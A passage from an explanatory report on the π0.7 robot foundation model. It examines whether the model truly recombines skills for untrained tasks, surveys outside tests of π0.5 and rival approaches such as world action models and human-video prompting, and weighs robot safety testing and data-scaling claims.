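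Chen and colleagues also labeled what π0.5 did in 381 attempts at altered tasks. In 69% it carried out a familiar behavior, usually the original task, and in 27% it did what the new situation required or came close. In nine of the 381 attempts, the researchers swapped the target with another object, then moved that other object 10 cm from the target's usual place. Each time, the robot followed the wrong object to its new position, so it had chosen a familiar behavior and adjusted it to what its cameras showed.

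π0.7 found the air fryer's handle in an unfamiliar kitchen, but this doesn't rule out recall, because a model can adjust a remembered behavior to a new position without having understood the task. Changes that leave the old behavior valid are therefore weak tests. *RageVLA* (2026) separates these changes from the others in LIBERO-PRO's results. X-VLA, for instance, scores 88% when only the wording or the objects' appearance changes, and 4% when the positions or the task change. These are leaderboard figures, so the faulty code may have made the 4% too low.

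π0.7 may be less prone to this kind of recall than the models in these experiments, which had been fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks. Chen and colleagues found that variety helps a great deal. They recorded 400 demonstrations on a real UR5e arm, either all in one layout or spread over four layouts that required different movements. With the target in a new position, the model trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts and the one trained on four in 30 of 40. A special training procedure that paired the layouts raised this to 35.

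π0.7's evaluation lacks a measure of how far the test tasks are from the training data. *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization* (2025) introduced AGNOSTOS, a benchmark with 18 simulated training tasks and 23 new ones for testing. According to *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (2026), 13 of the new tasks share some objects or actions with the training tasks and 10 share neither. A model that does well on the 13 but fails on the 10 can recombine what it knows but not go beyond it. The VLAs tested so far did not do well on the new tasks, according to *Zero-WAM* (2026).

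### Retraining without the air fryer

Physical Intelligence could settle much of the dispute by removing recordings from the training data, retraining the model and repeating the air fryer test. It has run a similar experiment for short new tasks, leaving out its most varied data, but not for the air fryer task. Removing progressively broader categories of recordings would show how closely a training example must resemble a task for π0.7 to perform it.

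| Recordings removed | Result if π0.7 needs close examples | Result if it recombines freely |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of equal size | Little change | Little change |
| All air fryers | Large drop | Little change |
| Anything going into a kitchen appliance | Almost complete failure | Small drop |
| All drawers, baskets and other parts that slide out | Almost complete failure | Large drop, because a necessary skill is missing |

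For comparison, each category would need a random sample of the same size. The company would also have to remove the same material from the world model's training data, or the subgoal images could reintroduce it. It couldn't remove what the backbone had learned about air fryers from the web, but that knowledge doesn't include arm movements. The people coaching the robot shouldn't know which version they are working with, and they should give every version the same instructions.

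With 30 attempts per version, a fall in the success rate from 80% to 50% would probably be real, but a fall to 70% could easily be chance. Training the same version twice can also give different results, so the company would ideally train several copies of each. This would be expensive for a model with 5 billion parameters.

Outside developers can't do this experiment. They may be able to repeat the test with the cubes and plates through Physical Intelligence's hosted service, but they would need access to the original training data to find out which examples the models were trained on.

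An easier option is to plan the test before training the next model. The company could list a few hundred pairings of motions and objects, choose 50 at random and keep them out of the data it collects. It would still have to search the public datasets and the videos of people for those pairings. After training, it could test all 50 and publish every result, along with the closest recording it found for each. Someone who wants the robot to use a new pressure cooker could then look up how it did on tasks equally far from its training data.

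## Where does it fail, and what has not been tested?

π0.7 fails most often on the tasks that make it interesting. On trained tasks, where Physical Intelligence often measured success rates above 90%, it usually fails fewer than ten times in 100 attempts. On new tasks or new pairings of task and robot, where the range is 60% to 80%, it fails 20 to 40 times. The company doesn't specify which tests the lower range covers. It scored the coached kitchen tasks by progress, so the share of attempts that ended with a potato in a closed air fryer could lie outside that range.

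### How errors add up

A robot that succeeds at 80% of new tasks may still not be ready for household use, because household jobs often consist of several tasks in a row. Suppose making breakfast takes five unfamiliar tasks and success at one doesn't affect the others. The robot would complete all five 33% of the time if it succeeded at each task 80% of the time (0.8⁵), and 77% of the time if it succeeded at each 95% of the time. To complete breakfast 90% of the time, it would have to succeed at each task about 98% of the time.

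| Success at each task | All of 5 tasks | All of 10 tasks | All of 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Retries help here, as they do in coaching. At 80% per task, a second try at each would raise the chance of a complete breakfast from 33% to 82%, if the second try is as likely to work as the first. If half the failures instead have a lasting cause, such as a knob that the gripper can't hold, one retry would raise success at each task only to about 89%, and the chance of a complete breakfast to 55%. A retry doesn't help if nobody notices the failure, or if the failure can't be undone, as when the robot drops the eggs.

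The table may also be too pessimistic. If most failures come from a few difficult kitchens, the robot will complete more of its sequences elsewhere than the table shows.

### Failures that are hard to predict

One known weakness of π0.7 is that it needs coaching on long, unfamiliar tasks. BusinessGhana quotes Levine as saying, "You can't tell it, 'Hey, go make me some toast.'"

A user can't tell in advance which short new tasks will work from a plain instruction, and Shi says the company's own researchers find this hard too. The paper states that "some" short new tasks work well without any preparation, which suggests that others do not, but it doesn't name any that failed. The 60% to 80% range therefore describes tasks that the company chose to report, and someone who picks a task at random could see worse results.

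The published control loop also has no step where the robot judges whether it can do a task, gives up or asks for help. It keeps moving until someone ends the attempt. For a person supervising several robots, this may be a bigger problem than the failure rate, since a robot that reliably asked for help would need attention only when it asked.

### Hardware and running time

π0.7 receives no readings of touch or force from the robots' two-jawed grippers, so it has to judge from the camera images whether it is crushing a tomato. The tests didn't include hands with fingers or robots that walk. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls both, according to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It can tie knots and seal a plastic bag with a five-fingered hand.

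The coached kitchen tasks took up to five minutes. The paper reports no π0.7 run close to the espresso specialist's 13 hours, so we don't know how well π0.7 performs over a full working day.

π0.7 needs five data-center processors when it uses subgoal images. Few robots could carry that many, so most would depend on a network connection. Some of the companies that tried Physical Intelligence's hosted service had connectivity problems. If the connection dropped for more than a second, most of the robots in the π0.7 tests would finish their current chunk of actions and need some other way to stop safely.

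### Who ran the tests

Physical Intelligence designed, ran and scored the tests. Apart from the ten operators in the shirt-folding study, it compared π0.7 only with its own models. These comparisons help measure progress from π0.6 to π0.7, but they don't show whether another company's model would have done better. The paper doesn't say whether the scorers knew which model was controlling the robot, which could affect judgments such as how neatly a shirt is folded.

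The team told reporters that standardized benchmarks for robotics don't really exist, which makes its claims hard to verify from outside. No robot benchmark is as widely accepted as the main ones for language models, but some already existed. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboArena, a 2025 benchmark for which seven academic institutions made 612 comparisons on Franka arms. Each comparison ran two models back to back in the same scene without telling the evaluator which was which. π0.7's training data includes recordings from Franka arms, so the company could probably have entered a version of the model.

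No outside group appears to have published a test of π0.7, and outsiders have had little opportunity to run one. Physical Intelligence has published the weights of π0 and π0.5 but not those of π0.7. Its hosted service has a waiting list and is built around fine-tuning. Testing a fine-tuned model would show how well it adapts to a customer's task, but not whether π0.7 can do new tasks without fine-tuning, which is the company's main claim.

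### What outsiders found with π0.5

The best available substitute for π0.7 is π0.5, which other researchers can download. Its results show how a model from the same series performs when someone outside the company chooses the tasks. They can't be read as scores for π0.7, because π0.5 is two versions older and did worse than π0.7 in most of the company's comparisons.

Nguyen and colleagues tested π0.5, four other VLAs and three general-purpose AI models between September and October 2026. In one part of the study, operators at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories, made up tasks with whatever objects were at hand. The VLAs had been trained on the type of robot but not on the task. Across 5,699 comparisons, no model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six categories, such as opening and closing things or handling cloth. Success fell from 30.7% on the tasks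 operators rated easiest to 0.4% on those they rated hardest.

In the other part, the researchers fine-tuned each VLA on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site on the same robot. π0.5 then did very well on three types of arm, but it and the other four models failed every time on a humanoid.

In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set harder tasks, including plugging in a charger, hanging up mugs and taking apart LEGO. They trained ten models on demonstrations from three two-armed robots and gave each model 180 attempts. π0.5 came first with a success rate of 12.8%. Expert operators steering the same robots succeeded every time, so the hardware could do the tasks.

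| Test of π0.5 | Training for the task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks made up on site (Nguyen and colleagues) | None | At most 13% in any category |
| Five tasks on a low-cost SO-101 arm (same study) | 100 demonstrations per task | 77.6% |
| Five tasks on a Franka arm (same study) | 100 demonstrations per task | 84% |
| Five tasks on a two-armed YAM robot (same study) | 100 demonstrations per task | 93.6% |
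| Five tasks on a G1 humanoid (same study) | 100 demonstrations per task | 0% |
| 18 tasks on three two-armed robots (Chen and colleagues) | The benchmark's demonstrations | 12.8% |

The same model scored 93.6% in one test and 12.8% in another, though it had trained on demonstrations of the tasks in both. A success rate is therefore little evidence of a robot model's ability unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were, and this includes the 60% to 80% reported for π0.7. Pressing a French press plunger and wiping a ruler are probably easier than plugging in a charger.

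Small differences in how success is defined can also change the results. When π0.5 used the Franka arm to close a laptop, it got the lid at least nearly shut in all 25 attempts but completed the task in only 17. A more lenient scorer could have reported a success rate of 100% instead of 68%.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the models' ranking changed considerably between types of robot and after fine-tuning, so π0.7's lead over π0.6 on Physical Intelligence's robots may not carry over to different hardware. Entering both models in a blind test like this one would be a good way to find out.

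### People nearby and dangerous instructions

The π0.7 paper reports no test in which someone gave the robot a dangerous instruction or reached into its workspace, and no case in which the robot refused to do something. The closest it comes to testing safety is in its scoring criteria, which give the robot a point for driving through a door without bumping into the frame and a point for putting a knife back safely after slicing a zucchini. The paper doesn't report how often staff had to stop an attempt to prevent damage.

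Evaluators have also stopped tests of other models for safety reasons. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, evaluators stopped one model's trials on a drawer task after one attempt and stopped Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 on a microwave task after nine. They counted the remaining attempts as failures.

The published control loop does not screen instructions for harm before the robot carries them out. The reversed bussing test rewarded π0.7 for following an unusual instruction, to throw dishes in the trash. A model that is better at obeying such requests will probably also be better at carrying out harmful ones, so the missing check matters more as instruction following improves.

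Slow reactions are a separate problem when the robot works near people. On the UR5e, π0.7 can take almost 1.4 seconds to react, and an arm moving at 25 cm per second would travel about 35 cm in that time. Many robot arms have a built-in safety stop that doesn't depend on the model, but a stop triggered by a collision can't protect a person from a knife in the gripper.

Google DeepMind does test for some of these risks. In its system, a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 directs the model that moves the robot, much as the high-level policy directs π0.7. In July 2026 the company introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for this role. According to Parada, it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls (requests to run other software, such as the model that moves the robot), predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

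Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only after the area was clear. It also did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. They present those safety results as a chart, but give exact figures for how well the model keeps track of a task:

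- It sorted video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy. Random guessing would get about 20%.
- It identified the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds.

These abilities matter for safety because a supervising model that misjudges what a robot is doing can't stop it in time. A one-second error is harmless while the robot folds a towel but could cause a burn while it pours hot coffee.

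Google DeepMind warns in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that the feature that stops the robot near people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users not to rely on that model in healthcare, transportation or other work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

Safety checks can also go outside the model. *LEASH* (2026) introduces 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks for testing the safety of robots that run on general AI models. It also describes a separate software layer that checks both the task and the robot's actions, and reports that this layer made the robots safer. The layer is designed to work with nearly any such system, so a developer could probably give π0.7 a similar one.

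Physical Intelligence could start with its existing kitchen tasks. It could tell the robot to toast a bagel that is still in its plastic bag, or to close the air fryer on a dummy hand, and count how often the robot carries out the instruction.

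## How else are robots being taught to do untrained tasks?

π0.7 relies on varied robot recordings and a prompt that describes them in detail. In 2026, other developers worked toward the same goal in different ways. Some recorded far more data without robots or trained networks to predict video. Others showed the robot a person doing the task, or put a large general-purpose model in charge. No published test appears to compare π0.7 with any of these systems, but several include π0.5.

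### Recording with handheld grippers

Every hour of teleoperation needs a robot. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi avoids this by having people pick things up with handheld grippers that record movements and camera images. Xiaomi (2026) reports collecting 100,000 hours of data this way in more than 1,700 settings, including homes, factories and outdoor spaces.

That is too much for people to label. According to the technical report, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), software cut the recordings into segments of equal length, and a vision-language model described how the grippers and objects moved in each one. This took about two weeks. These text labels serve the same purpose as π0.7's subgoal images.

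Xiaomi then trained the model on about 10,000 more hours of data, mostly from real robots, with ordinary instructions. Xiaomi expressed each movement relative to the gripper's current position and orientation, so that moving forward is represented by the same numbers whether the gripper is handheld or attached to a robot.

To find out how much the handheld recordings help, the company trained versions of the model on different amounts of them and tested each on a real robot.

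| Handheld recordings | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours added 27 percentage points and the last 10,000 added six. The test used at most a fifth of the full 100,000-hour dataset, so the benefit of using all of it is unknown. The test tasks, such as putting away shoes and tidying a sofa, were also in the robot training data. Only the rooms and objects were new, so this result, like π0.5's in unfamiliar homes, is about new settings.

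Xiaomi still fine-tuned the model for new tasks on a real robot. With an average of less than ten hours of data per task, the model succeeded in 75% of attempts at jobs such as refilling a printer, compared with 40% for π0.5.

The best evidence on untrained tasks comes from RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Sixteen of them combine familiar skills in ways that don't appear in the training data. Xiaomi's model succeeded 32.1% of the time on these, compared with 14.9% for the next best model and 1.2% for π0.5. Xiaomi's model did much better on combinations it had trained on, succeeding 57.1% of the time.

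Results are less encouraging on another benchmark, RoboDojo. Its simulated part includes eight "Open" tasks, which Chen and colleagues designed to require familiar skills in new contexts. Xiaomi's model did better on these tasks than the nine others in its comparison, but succeeded only 3.58% of the time. Training on far more data has helped robots recombine skills, but they still don't do it reliably.

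### Predicting the video as well as the movement

A world action model starts from a network that predicts how a scene will change, typically a video generator, and also learns to produce movements. Nvidia's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* distinguishes world action models from VLAs by this starting point.

Ye, Ge and colleagues argue in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) that video contains physical knowledge that labels lack. Pictures and text from the web helped RT-2 find Taylor Swift's photograph, but they can't teach a VLA to untie a shoelace if that skill is missing from the robot data. A video of someone untying a shoelace shows which end the person pulled and how the loop shrank, details that a caption might leave out. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second gives a network 300 frames to learn from, but perhaps only one caption.

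Ye and colleagues built their model, DreamZero, on an open video generator with 14 billion parameters. It predicts future frames and movements together, which they break down as

p(video, movement | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(movement | past, video)

The second factor is inverse dynamics, the same problem π0.7 solves when it receives a subgoal image. The instruction appears only in the first factor, so once the network has predicted a video of a lace coming undone, it only has to infer which movements would produce that video.

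The researchers trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of varied recordings from one type of two-armed robot, then gave it ten tasks that weren't in that data, including ironing and untying shoelaces. It averaged 39.5% task progress. The best VLA averaged 16.3%, although it had trained on much other robot data before training on the same 500 hours. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction.

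A second test used a Franka arm and 20 tasks whose verbs were not in the training data. DreamZero succeeded in 9 of 40 attempts, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 in five and π0.5 in three. DreamZero did best, as expected, but with so few attempts the gap could be chance. DreamZero is also a much larger network than π0.5. Ye and colleagues found that larger video models controlled the robot better, so size probably explains part of the advantage.

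Most of DreamZero's failures began when it generated a wrong video, which the robot then followed accurately. π0.7 is partly protected from this because the network that moves the arms also receives the instruction directly. But better video generators should improve models like DreamZero without any new robot data.

Generating video is slow. DreamZero first took 5.7 seconds to produce each chunk of movement. The researchers cut this to 0.15 seconds with a newer processor, several software changes and a version of the model that produces the movement before it has finished removing noise from the video.

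Companies have adopted the approach too. The robot maker 1X claims in *From Video to Action* that its humanoid, NEO, can handle new motions and tasks without pretraining on large-scale robot data. The video-generation company Runway released an open world action model, Praxis-1, on 30 September 2026. Runway's *Praxis-1 is now available* describes video training as a head start before fine-tuning on a new robot, which is a more modest claim than saying a robot can do untrained tasks.

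It is hard to tell which features of these models matter. *OpenWAM*, an open framework for building them, points out that existing systems often differ in their video model, training and way of producing movements at the same time. Comparing π0.6 with π0.7 presents the same difficulty.

### Showing the robot a human video

π0.7's coach has to be present while the robot learns a long new task. A video needs recording only once, and it can show how to hold a tool as well as when to use it. The robot's model receives the video as part of its prompt and doesn't change its parameters. This is in-context learning, which language models do when they pick up a pattern from a few examples in a conversation.

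The Chinese company Galaxea uses this method in G0.7, a world action model it released on 24 November 2026. *星海图新一代具身基础模型G0.7* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes two tests. In one, a person demonstrates a sorting rule with seven objects and three boxes, and the robot then has to choose the right object and box. A random guess would be right about 5% of the time. In the other, the robot has to keep track of an object hidden under one of several cups while they are shuffled.

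| | Familiar conditions | Outside the training distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the object under a cup | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Sorting by demonstration | 93.3% | 66.7% |

The sorting result is more relevant because the cup game mainly tests memory. The report doesn't explain how the tests outside the training distribution differed from the training data or how many attempts the robot made. All four figures are consistent with 15 attempts each. If the robot made 15 attempts at sorting, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 85%. An extra training stage devoted to in-context learning raised the average for the two tasks outside the training distribution from about 73% to 93.3%.

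Galaxea also tested G0.7 on picking up and placing objects without fine-tuning. It succeeded in 48% of 25 attempts on one robot and 54% of 50 on another. These results are little evidence of new skills, since picking and placing is among the most common things robots learn. But training on human video did help. On the second robot, a version trained only on robot data succeeded 12% of the time.

*Entangle* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. A two-armed robot attempted six tasks absent from its training, including wringing a towel and using a computer mouse, with only a human video as instruction. Over ten attempts per task, it averaged 83.5 points out of 100. It scored 91 on the task with deliberately odd destinations, which is similar to putting dishes in the trash.

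Their training data consists of pairs of videos, one of a robot and one of a person making the same movements at the same time. For about 5,300 pairs, people watched a robot recording and copied the movements as it played. For the other 16,000, AI tools replaced the robot's arms with human hands. When the researchers instead paired each robot recording with a different human video of the same task, the average score fell to 41.3. A model not trained on the pairs scored zero.

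Matching the videos isn't enough by itself, because a network can still recognize the task and ignore how the person did it. Xiang and colleagues therefore added a second loss, which compares the predicted movement with several recordings of the same task:

loss = −log [ e^(−d₁/T) / (e^(−d₁/T) + e^(−d₂/T) + …) ]

Here d₁ is the squared distance from the prediction to the recording that matches the human video, d₂ and so on are the squared distances to the others, and T sets how sharply the loss separates them. Suppose there are two recordings, one passing an obstacle on the left and one on the right, and T is 1. A path halfway between them might have a squared distance of 1 from each, giving a loss of 0.69. A path identical to the matching recording would have squared distances of 0 and 4, giving a loss of 0.02. Without this loss, the robot drifted toward the middle and hit the obstacle,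 and its score on that task fell from 62 to 20.

A robot can succeed at some untrained tasks without following a demonstration. In a simulated test of seven such tasks, the model succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.0% for *Zero-WAM*, an earlier system that also takes a human video as its instruction. A version that never received a human video still succeeded 46.2% of the time. It did slightly better than the full model at putting bread in a basket, because the scene made the goal obvious, but it stacked three blocks only 2.3% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the full model. Success at tasks like stacking is therefore much better evidence that a robot follows the demonstration.

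The robot may also follow a demonstration too literally. When the table was empty, it still went through the motions of passing a pen from one gripper to the other. In other trials it adapted sensibly. After watching a person use a brush and dustpan, for instance, it used a banana to sweep a block into a box. Xiang and colleagues present these adaptations as individual examples without a success rate, and they ran all their real-world tests on one robot.

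### Letting a general model direct the robot

A large general-purpose model can already describe what an air fryer is for and the steps for using it. The simplest way to use this knowledge is to have the model plan the task and a VLA carry out the movements, as in Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2. That system's reasoning model can also use a robot's existing software. Hansen and Xu describe it fetching a snack with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, by calling the robot's own functions for walking and grasping.

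Google DeepMind has published less about how well this works on untrained tasks. Parada reports that a smaller model in the family can adapt to a new two-armed robot, typically with fewer than 200 examples, but gives no success rates for tasks without training data. In November 2026, the company announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 and a trial in which a humanoid packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, which shows reliability at one factory job rather than the ability to do new ones.

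*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) tests what a general model contributes under a similar division of labor. It compares π0.5 with Pigey, a system that uses AI agents to organize a robot's work. π0.5 put an eggplant on a plate in four of five attempts when the instruction named it, but failed all five when the instruction described it as an ingredient of ratatouille. Across four tasks of this kind, Pigey succeeded in all 20 attempts and π0.5 in none. As with π0.7 and the soup spoon, the hard part was identifying the object, so the result doesn't show that a planner can supply a movement the robot model lacks.

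*MotorMind* (2026) describes a robot controlled by a general vision-language model instead of a VLA. The model had no training on robot movements. On altered versions of benchmark tasks, it succeeded in 53.8% of 240 attempts, about the same as OpenVLA-OFT (51.2%), which was fine-tuned on the original tasks.

In a similar experiment in November, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, let language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, even though it wasn't built specifically for robots.

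How much we can learn about movement from such a score depends on what the model controls. Anthropic tested language models on several robot bodies and found that the type of control mattered as much as the model. The same model could look weak when it set the motor forces directly and strong when it supervised a controller that could already move the robot. On the humanoid, the models made progress only with the higher-level types of control.

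### Which numbers can be compared?

Very few, because nearly every team chose its own robot, tasks and scoring.

| System | What was new in the test | Result | π0.5 in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Combinations of known skills, simulated | 32.1% success | 1.2% |
| DreamZero | Verbs, on a Franka arm | 22.5% success | 7.5% |
| Pigey | Indirect descriptions of objects | 100% success | 0% |
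| Entangle | Whole tasks, each shown in a video | 83.5 of 100 points | Not tested |
| G0.7 | Sorting outside the training distribution | 66.7% success | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Control of a simulated humanoid | 61% success | Not reported |
| π0.7 | Shirt folding on the UR5e arms | 80% success | Not reported |

Only numbers in the same row are comparable, with some allowance for differences in training. Entangle's 83.5 includes partial credit, which can make a large difference. In DreamZero's Franka result, task progress was 49% but the success rate was only 22.5%. "Untrained" also means different things in different studies. Ye and colleagues count folding socks as a new task for a robot that has folded shirts, whereas π0.7's shirt test involved a familiar task on a different robot.

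The systems also can't be compared by how far each one beats π0.5, because that depends on how hard the test is. π0.5 scored close to zero on Xiaomi's unfamiliar combinations, so even a modest success rate there is many times higher. On an easier test where π0.5 succeeds half the time, no model could do more than twice as well.

Shared benchmarks avoid these problems, and some now include models of both types. On Nvidia's leaderboard for simulated tasks, a policy based on the company's Cosmos 3 world model succeeded in 112 of 420 attempts in one category, compared with 98 for π0-FAST and 27 for π0.

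### Robots that use several methods at once

Most of the newer systems combine these methods. π0.7 uses generated images from a world model that learned partly from videos of people. G0.7 combines video prediction, human recordings and demonstrations in the prompt, and Galaxea designed it to take instructions from a general model such as GPT. When Xiang and colleagues showed their robot an AI-generated video instead of a human one, the robot pushed a pen holder forward and gathered three pens, as the video showed. In principle, a general model could plan a new task, a video generator could illustrate it, and the robot could follow the video without a human demonstration.

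The developers disagree about whether a robot needs to generate pictures of the future while it works. π0.7 needed them to put food back in the fridge. G0.7 learns to predict video in training but normally doesn't generate it on the robot, which lets it produce a chunk of movement in 60 milliseconds, more than seven times faster than when it generates the video first. According to 杨, G0.7 without fine-tuning succeeded in 39 of 75 pick-and-place attempts when it generated video, and in the same number when it didn't.

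These results may not conflict, because picking and placing is a short, familiar task, and π0.7's generated images also made little difference to its short tasks. Galaxea could test this by running both versions of G0.7 on a task that reverses what the robot usually does. If the faster version did just as well, Physical Intelligence might be able to get the benefit of its world model from training alone, without the four extra processors needed to run it.

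## Does recombining skills bring general-purpose robots sooner?

Physical Intelligence argues that recombining skills would bring general-purpose robots sooner, mainly because they would need fewer recordings. If a robot needs its own recordings for every task, the amount of recording grows with the number of tasks, and people can always think of another one. If it can recombine skills, each new recording helps with many tasks, and the amount of recording grows only with the number of separate skills. Physical Intelligence predicts that a model able to do this at scale would let people "prompt, coach, and explain things to a robot" instead of recording more movements, as they have to now.

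The argument that recombining skills would bring general-purpose robots sooner seems sound. How much time recombining saves depends on how often skills combine without extra data, and Physical Intelligence has not published that figure for π0.7.

### What 5,000 combinations cost

Twenty actions, such as opening, pouring and wiping, 50 kinds of object and five kinds of robot make 20 × 50 × 5 = 5,000 combinations. Some are useless, like pouring a towel, but a real home contains far more than 50 kinds of object. If each combination takes 100 recordings, the total is 500,000, nearly four times as many as Google collected for RT-2. At the pace Lee reports for that project, its 13 robots would need more than five years to collect them.

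Now suppose the model can learn about each action, object and robot separately, from 1,000 varied recordings of each. Every recording shows one action, one object and one robot, so it counts toward all three. Covering the 50 kinds of object takes 50,000 recordings, which also provide 2,500 for each action and 10,000 for each robot.

In practice, some combinations will fail and need 100 recordings of their own. The last two columns of the table show how these extra recordings change the total.

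| Recordings needed for | No recombination | Free recombination | 10% of combinations fail | 40% of combinations fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 combinations | 500,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| One more action | 25,000 | 1,000 | 3,500 | 11,000 |
| One more kind of robot | 100,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 41,000 |

Recombination saves the most recording when the company adds something new, because a new robot otherwise has to learn 1,000 combinations from the beginning. But even if only one combination in ten fails, half of all the recordings go toward fixing those failures.

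A combination can fail for several reasons. The parts may not be separable. Pulling out an air fryer basket and twisting off a jar lid are both "opening", but the movements have little in common, so a robot that has learned one still can't do the other. A skill may also be too imprecise for its new use. A loose grip on a peeler is good enough for putting it in a drawer but not for peeling a carrot. Errors can also build up, because each step starts from wherever the previous one left things. If they grow too large, the robot ends up in a situation that none of its recordings cover.

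π0.7's success rates of 60% to 80% don't show which column of the table it belongs in. An average of 80% could mean that every new combination works four times out of five, in which case they all need improvement. It could also mean that four combinations out of five always work and the fifth never does, in which case only that one needs recordings.

### Does capability grow faster than the data?

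Levine claims that capabilities grow "more than linearly" with data once a model starts recombining skills, which is a stronger claim than that recombination saves money. In the interview that BusinessGhana reprinted, he said that language and vision models had already shown this kind of growth.

The example shows how this could be true. Doubling everything, to 40 actions, 100 kinds of object and ten kinds of robot, multiplies the number of combinations by eight, from 5,000 to 40,000. If skills recombine freely, covering them all takes only twice as many recordings. Without recombination, twice as many recordings would cover only twice as many combinations.

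Whether growth looks faster than linear also depends on what one counts. The number of tasks a robot can do could grow this way for a long time, but its success rate on a fixed set of tasks can't exceed 100% and usually rises more slowly as it gets closer to that limit. Xiaomi's tests with handheld recordings showed such a slowdown.

The experiments in the π0.7 paper can't settle this question. The folding experiment compared four dataset sizes, but only on one task, which was in the training data. The test on new tasks compared models trained with and without the most varied recordings. It showed that variety helps, but comparing only two levels of variety can't show whether the gains accelerate as variety increases.

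Researchers could test Levine's claim directly by training three models, on a quarter, half and all of the varied data, and trying each on the same long list of new tasks. If the models could do 10, 25 and 60 of the tasks, the count would more than double each time the data doubled, as the claim implies. If they could do 10, 18 and 30, more data would still help, but each additional recording would add less than the one before.

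### Sentences instead of demonstrations

Coaching could reduce the cost further. Teleoperation is slow because it happens in real time. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg points out that eight hours of it produce just eight hours of data. Coaching happens in real time too, so it saves money only if the robot needs fewer coaching sessions than demonstrations, or if the sessions need less skilled staff.

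Words also depend less on the robot than movements do. A recording of joint angles from a small arm can't simply be replayed on a larger one, but "open the air fryer" means the same thing for both. In principle, a company could coach one robot through a task and reuse the lesson on its other robots. But the high-level policy that learns from coaching also uses camera images, so it would have to work when those images show a different arm.

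Coaching doesn't teach the robot new movements, so those would still need demonstrations or reinforcement learning. A robot that already succeeds in more than half its attempts is a good candidate for reinforcement learning, because it produces plenty of successes to learn from.

The company also hopes that later models will reason their way through an unfamiliar task, so that no one has to coach them. Its models already do a little of this by breaking an instruction like "clean the kitchen" into smaller steps, as the company's researcher Tobi Springenberg explained in Sequoia Capital's late-2025 interview *Training General Robots for Any Task*. π0.7's prompt would make it easy to go further, since the next step and the subgoal images can come from any source. A better language model could write the steps without any new robot recordings. This is still a plan, though, because the paper includes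 no experiment on reasoning.

### Is there enough robot data?

The best-known objection is that robots have no source of training data comparable to the internet, which language models could learn from. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset reported at the time came to about one year. Goldberg cites a post by Kevin Black, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, for the first figure, so the company is aware of the problem.

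Goldberg calculated that a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years at the rate at which data was then being collected. That rate has since risen greatly. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of handheld recordings amount to 11 years. The American company Dyna Robotics has more than 200,000 hours of pretraining data, or almost 23 years, according to 董 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*, a Chinese report on a July 2026 robotics forum in Shanghai. Measured against Dyna's data, the gap has shrunk from 100,000 to 1 to about 4,400 to 1. But Dyna's data includes videos of people, and Xiaomi's recordings were made without robots.

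At the same forum, Yao Maoqing of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot estimated that robots will need about 100 million hours of data before they can follow open-ended instructions and do common tasks without further training. Recording that much in one year would take 50,000 operators working 2,000 hours each. At $20 an hour, their wages alone would come to $2 billion, which a large company could afford. Yao also runs a business that supplies robot data, and so has a commercial reason to think that robots need a lot of it.

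The estimate is for a success rate of 70% to 80% on common tasks. Physical Intelligence already reports 60% to 80% on new tasks and new pairings of task and robot. It hasn't published the size of π0.7's dataset, but π\*0.6's demonstrations came to tens of thousands of hours, thousands of times less than Yao's figure. Either the industry needs far less data than Yao thinks, or the tasks in the π0.7 paper are easier than the ones Yao has in mind. The second explanation is plausible, because success rates in outside tests of π0.5 ranged from zero to above 90%, depending on the task and robot.

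Counting hours also exaggerates the gap in one respect, because a robot model doesn't start from nothing. Karol Hausman told Sequoia Capital that a robot learning only from its own recordings would have to experience everything in the world to acquire common sense. Building on a vision-language model avoids this, since that model has already learned from the internet what things like air fryers are, and the robot data only has to teach it how to move.

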